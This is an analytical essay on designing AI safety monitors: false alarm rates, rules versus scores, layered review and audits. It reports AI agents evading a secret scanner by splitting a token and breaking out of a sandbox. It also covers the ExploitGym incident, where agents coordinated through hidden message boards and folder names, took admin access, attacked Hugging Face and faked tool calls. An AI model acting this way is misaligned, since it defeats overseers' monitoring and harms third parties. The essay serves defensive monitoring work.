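| 0.05% | Anthropic's 2026 figure | 5,000 | 1 in 560 |
| 0.0001% | Needed for about half of alarms to be real | 10 | 1 in 2 |

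If each review takes five minutes, 100,000 alarms a day would take more than 8,000 hours to review, enough work for about 1,000 full-time reviewers. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, about 50 reviewers would be enough. The cost-loss rule supports a similar conclusion. At the earlier figures of $50 per review and $500,000 saved per failure caught, 100,000 reviews would cost $5 million a day and save $4.5 million. At a 0.05% false positive rate, reviews would cost about $250,000 a day and save the same $4.5 million. If failures were that expensive, reviewing every alarm would be well worth the cost even if only 1 in 560 were a real failure.

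Requiring two monitors to agree reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if the monitors erred independently. If two monitors each flagged 1% of harmless interactions independently, both would flag only 0.01% of them, or 1,000 a day. In Karne's test, pairs of monitors, each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, flagged 1.5% to 1.9% between them, which implies that both flagged about 0.1% to 0.5%. At that rate, there would be 10,000 to 50,000 false alarms a day. The overlap is larger than in the independent case because monitors tend to flag the same harmless prompts. The pair would also miss any failure that either monitor missed.

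Very low false positive rates are hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a monitor flags fewer than one harmless interaction in a million, testers would need to run it on about three million harmless interactions without a false alarm. Karne's 10,000 prompts are enough to set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate, but not for a rate of one in a million.

The hit rate is even harder to measure, because reviewers who read only flagged interactions never see the failures that the monitor missed. In this example, the monitor misses one failure a day. Reviewers would have to read about ten million randomly chosen unflagged interactions to find one.

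## Which parts of AI monitoring suit a hard trigger, and which a probability score?

A monitor that misses one failure in ten may be good enough for selecting what reviewers read, but not for protecting a production database. AI developers use monitors for at least four jobs, which differ in the information and time available and in how much harm mistakes cause.

| Job | Information available | Time to decide | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
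|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an action | The exact command, before it runs | Seconds at most | An interrupted task | Damage that nobody can undo |
| Ranking transcripts for review | The whole session | Hours or days | A few minutes of a reviewer's time | A failure that nobody learns from |
| Estimating how often failures happen | Many sessions, a few of them labelled | Weeks | An estimate that is too high, and unnecessary safeguards | An estimate that is too low, and false confidence |
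| Deciding when to pause a system | An alert and whatever responders can find out | Minutes or hours | Lost work | A failure that spreads |

### Blocking forbidden actions

A hard trigger works best when developers can name the exact action they want to prevent. If a coding agent should never delete a production database, a permission rule can refuse the command without estimating why the agent tried it. A score is a poor substitute, because a probe that catches 99% of attempted deletions still lets one in a hundred through, and the agent never has a legitimate reason to delete the database that would justify that risk.

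Rules are weaker when they trigger on a sign of the forbidden action instead of the action itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unattended for long periods that tried to get other systems' private solutions from a test's server. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner couldn't detect the whole string.

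A rule that blocked all connections to the server wouldn't have depended on recognising the token, but such a rule works only if the software can enforce it. The same model spent about an hour finding a hole in its *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running code. It then posted its results on GitHub, a public site, although its instructions were to post them only to Slack.

Many other actions are harmful only in some contexts. Deleting a folder, for example, is fine if the user asked for it. Coding agents have usually handled such actions by asking the user to approve each one, which combines a rule trigger with human judgement. Anthropic reports in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests. The rate may be high because most of the requests are harmless, but so many prompts could well cause alarm fatigue.

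Auto mode uses fixed rules to allow routine actions, such as reading files, and a classifier to decide on riskier ones. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. For 500 harmless actions, the user would face about two mistaken blocks instead of 500 permission prompts. Whether auto mode is safer than prompts depends on how many harmful actions users would have approved, which these figures don't measure. Someone who reads every request carefully may well be safer with prompts.

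OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called auto-review, in which a rule selects the actions to review and a second model judges them. When an action needs extra permissions, the second model reviews it, then either blocks it or asks the user.

### Ranking transcripts for review

Reviewers can read only so many transcripts a day, so they need a score to decide which to read first. If a set of pattern rules flags 5,000 transcripts and reviewers have time for 300, the rules alone give them no way to choose. Engineers could rank the transcripts by how many rules each one met, but that count is already a crude score. The score must tend to rank failures above other transcripts, but it doesn't have to be calibrated, so a raw probe or judge score is enough.

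A score can also cover the whole session. In OpenAI's split-token example, each step could look acceptable even though the sequence did not. After several such incidents, OpenAI stopped using the model internally and built a monitor that reviews the sequence of actions so far. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who decides whether to continue.

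OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. The test is weak evidence because OpenAI published no counts and the tasks came from the incidents that had prompted the new safeguards. In one of the misses, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill. A hard rule could have blocked this command, which did no harm only because it timed out.

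OpenAI has since tuned the system to interrupt users less often. The company says this didn't weaken the safeguards, but it gives no hit rates from before or after the change.

### Estimating how often failures happen

Counting alarms doesn't give the failure rate, because most alarms for rare failures are false. If *A* is the share of cases that raise an alarm, the formula for precision can be rearranged to estimate the base rate:

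*b* = (*A* − *F*) / (*H* − *F*)

The formula for estimating the failure rate from a rule's flags works for common failures but not for rare ones. Suppose a rule catches 90% of failures, and engineers believe its false positive rate is 1% when it is really 1.01%. If one session in a million is a failure, the formula gives an estimate of about 113 in a million.

Adding up probability scores can go wrong in the same way. If the scores are calibrated, their sum is the expected number of failures. But if the monitor assigns 1 in 10,000 to harmless-looking sessions whose real risk is 1 in a million, the total will be about a hundred times too high. So neither design can estimate a rare failure rate without a random sample that people have checked.

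The answer also depends on how investigators define a failure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of an incident at OpenAI, used an AI classifier to search about 1,300 transcripts. It found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Another search found 96 transcripts with faked tool calls but missed some cases the investigators already knew about, so they expect the true number to be higher.

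Counts of incidents detected by monitors are also too low. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The study itself could not count incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

### Deciding when to pause

Responders often have to decide whether to stop a system before they understand what it is doing. Suppose a pause costs $20,000 and stopping a real breach would save $2 million. Under the cost-loss rule, they should pause the system if there is more than a 1% chance that the alert is real, rather than wait until a breach seems likely.

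A probability helps designers decide which alerts justify a pause. For those alerts, a fixed rule saves responders from arguing about the odds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule. If a monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on stopping evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

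The decision to start or resume a large training run is slower and draws on more evidence. Developers can support it with a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In August 2026, OpenAI applied similar reasoning to training. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it tested its safeguards and gathered evidence about the model's behaviour in smaller runs. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the run restarted on 28 August. No single score could settle such a decision, though measured hit rates and past rule violations would be part of the argument.

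### A layered example

Most developers will need several of these designs at once. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day, 200 of which include a serious unauthorised action. The base rate is 1 in 5,000, but the company doesn't know that. It uses four layers, with invented results:

1. *Fixed rules* refuse a few actions, such as deleting production data or changing the monitor's settings. They stop 40 of the 200 failures and also block 60 harmless sessions.
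2. *An activation probe* scores all the other sessions. The 10,000 with the highest scores go to an LLM judge.
3. *The judge* ranks those 10,000, and reviewers read the top 300.
4. *Random audits* cover 1,000 sessions a day from the 999,600 that the first three layers neither blocked nor sent to reviewers.

| Layer | Sessions checked | Sessions blocked or passed on | Failures among them | Failures missed |
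|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 1,000,000 | 100 | 40 | 160, left to the probe |
| Probe | 999,900 | 10,000 | 120 | 40 |
| Judge | 10,000 | 300 | 100 | 20 |

The first three layers stop or find 140 of the 200 failures, and a third of the sessions the judge sends to reviewers are real failures. Running the judge on every session would cost about a hundred times as much.

Without the audits, the company would know about the 140 failures but not the other 60. Over 30 days, reviewers audit 30,000 sessions and should find about two failures. If they find exactly two, the company can estimate that it misses failures in 2/30,000 of 999,600 sessions, or about 67 a day. With the 140 it catches, that makes 207 failures a day, a base rate of about 1 in 4,800. The estimated hit rate is 140/207, or 68%.

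Two failures are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 241 missed failures a day, so the hit rate could be anywhere from 37% to 95%. The two transcripts can still help engineers improve the monitoring. If both show a kind of failure that the probe wasn't trained on, engineers can add examples of it to the training data or write a new rule.

Reviewers can get more from the same effort by auditing some groups more heavily. The judge rejects 9,700 sessions a day, 20 of which are failures. Auditing 100 of the rejected sessions a day for a month should uncover about six failures. The same number of audits among the 989,900 sessions that never reached the judge would probably uncover none. Finding the probe's misses therefore takes many more audits than finding the judge's. Engineers combining the results have to weight each group's failure rate by the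 group's size, or the heavily audited group will distort the total.

### How many audits are enough?

Random audits of unflagged sessions can put an upper bound on the rate of missed failures even when they find none. If a share *r* of the unflagged sessions are failures, the chance that *n* random audits find none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. After *n* clean audits, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

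| Rate to rule out | Clean audits needed | Reviewing time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 250,000 hours |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, the company needs twice as many audits.

Even a lot of auditing proves very little about the rarest failures. Suppose a catastrophic failure happens once in a million sessions, or once a day at this company. If 30,000 audits over a month found no missed failures, that would only rule out more than about 100 misses a day, so it couldn't distinguish an excellent monitor from one that never works. Engineers would have to stage failures and check whether the monitor catches them, which measures the hit rate only for the failures someone thought to stage.

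An LLM could do the audits far more cheaply than people, but it might miss the same failures the judge misses, so people would still need to check a random sample of its verdicts.

### OpenAI's layered monitor

The monitoring system OpenAI described in August 2026 has a similar structure. Activation classifiers check every token the model produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem, and the most serious alerts trigger the pause rule.

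The system is mandatory for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After deciding on 7 August that a newer model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended the system to all use of Astra with tools. That extension was a hard trigger based on an assessment of the model, not on its behavior in a particular session.

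OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The August description gives no hit rate, false positive rate or alert burden and doesn't mention random audits, so outsiders can't tell how well the layers work together.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while its earlier monitoring was in place, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can break into software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents looking for ways to cheat began leaving each other messages in Artifactory, a service that supplied their software packages.

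METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents hoped to learn how the test's scoring program worked. In its technical report, OpenAI gives this account of the warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team noticed agents using a message board and getting forbidden internet access | None described |
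| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, a search for open network connections | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't required |
| 5 July | An alert followed an Artifactory outage | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, took the service offline and blocked the known routes; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
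| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert in that period. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

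Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The alert on 27 June was correct, and responders found the message board, but the run continued. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

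Speed mattered too. On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, after the first alert and before the shutdown began. In a separate post, OpenAI calls for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

The incident doesn't show whether rules or scores work better, because OpenAI doesn't say which kind of monitor raised the alerts. It also had little chance to test *chain-of-thought monitoring*, which checks the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's technical report explains that this monitoring had focused on internal coding, not research work. (Its August post adds that it had also focused on frontier reinforcement learning runs. Both agree that coverage was incomplete.)

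OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but OpenAI developed the monitor knowing about the incident and doesn't report how many false alarms it raises. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and its investigation didn't cover how well the safeguards work.

An earlier page would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run. The new 30-minute rule is meant to make stopping more likely. On 27 June, responders had confirmed that the suspicious activity was real, so the rule would have required a pause if the alert had been in the most severe category. OpenAI doesn't say whether a port sweep would be in that category.

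The two reports also leave some doubt about whether monitors can trust transcripts. METR found that about 7% of the agents in its data had faked some tool calls, so the transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately use. The reports may be describing different logs. The fakes METR found were small tests, and the transcripts still showed the steps needed to set them up.

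### Recalibrating after an update

Changing the monitored model can change the scores even if the monitor stays the same. If a new version of an agent writes longer, more complicated programs, false alarms at a fixed threshold might rise from 0.1% to 0.3% of harmless sessions. Raising the threshold would restore the old workload but might also miss real failures, so engineers need to rerun known failures on the new version before deciding. An activation probe may also need retraining, because the same internal activations can have a different meaning in the new model.

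Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating thresholds and alert triggers on a regular schedule, such as monthly or quarterly, and after model updates, changes to safety filters and large shifts in use. They say developers should set limits for false positives and false negatives in advance, and should log and validate each recalibration. They also say rules that suppress alerts should be open to audit and should never hide severe alerts or new kinds of anomaly. These proposals are sensible, but the workshop paper doesn't test whether they reduce harm.

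The limit on false negatives is the hardest of these to apply, because a developer can count misses only through audits, staged failures or reports from people who were harmed.

### Objections to relying on scores

A score can drift as models and users change, so a threshold that worked in spring may be useless by autumn, but fixed rules can become outdated just as quickly. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the routes that agents had used to communicate in Artifactory. By 8 July, the agents had begun hiding messages in folder names. Both designs therefore need continued testing, though a permission rule lasts longer if it removes access altogether instead of blocking one method.

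Another objection is that developers have too few confirmed failures to calibrate a score. This is a strong reason not to treat a score of 0.001 as a real probability or estimate failure rates from such scores. It matters much less for ranking, which doesn't depend on calibration. A shortage of failures also leaves a rule's hit rate unknown. A rule's advantage is that engineers can read it and test whether it blocks the action it names.

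Scores can also make it unclear who is responsible. If a harmful session scores 0.04 and the threshold is 0.05, nobody decided to let that session through. But whoever chose the threshold accepted that some failures would score below it, so a developer can record who chose it, when, and on what evidence. Somebody must also have the authority to act on an alarm. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it would clarify who can pause or end an activity and who can approve resuming it.
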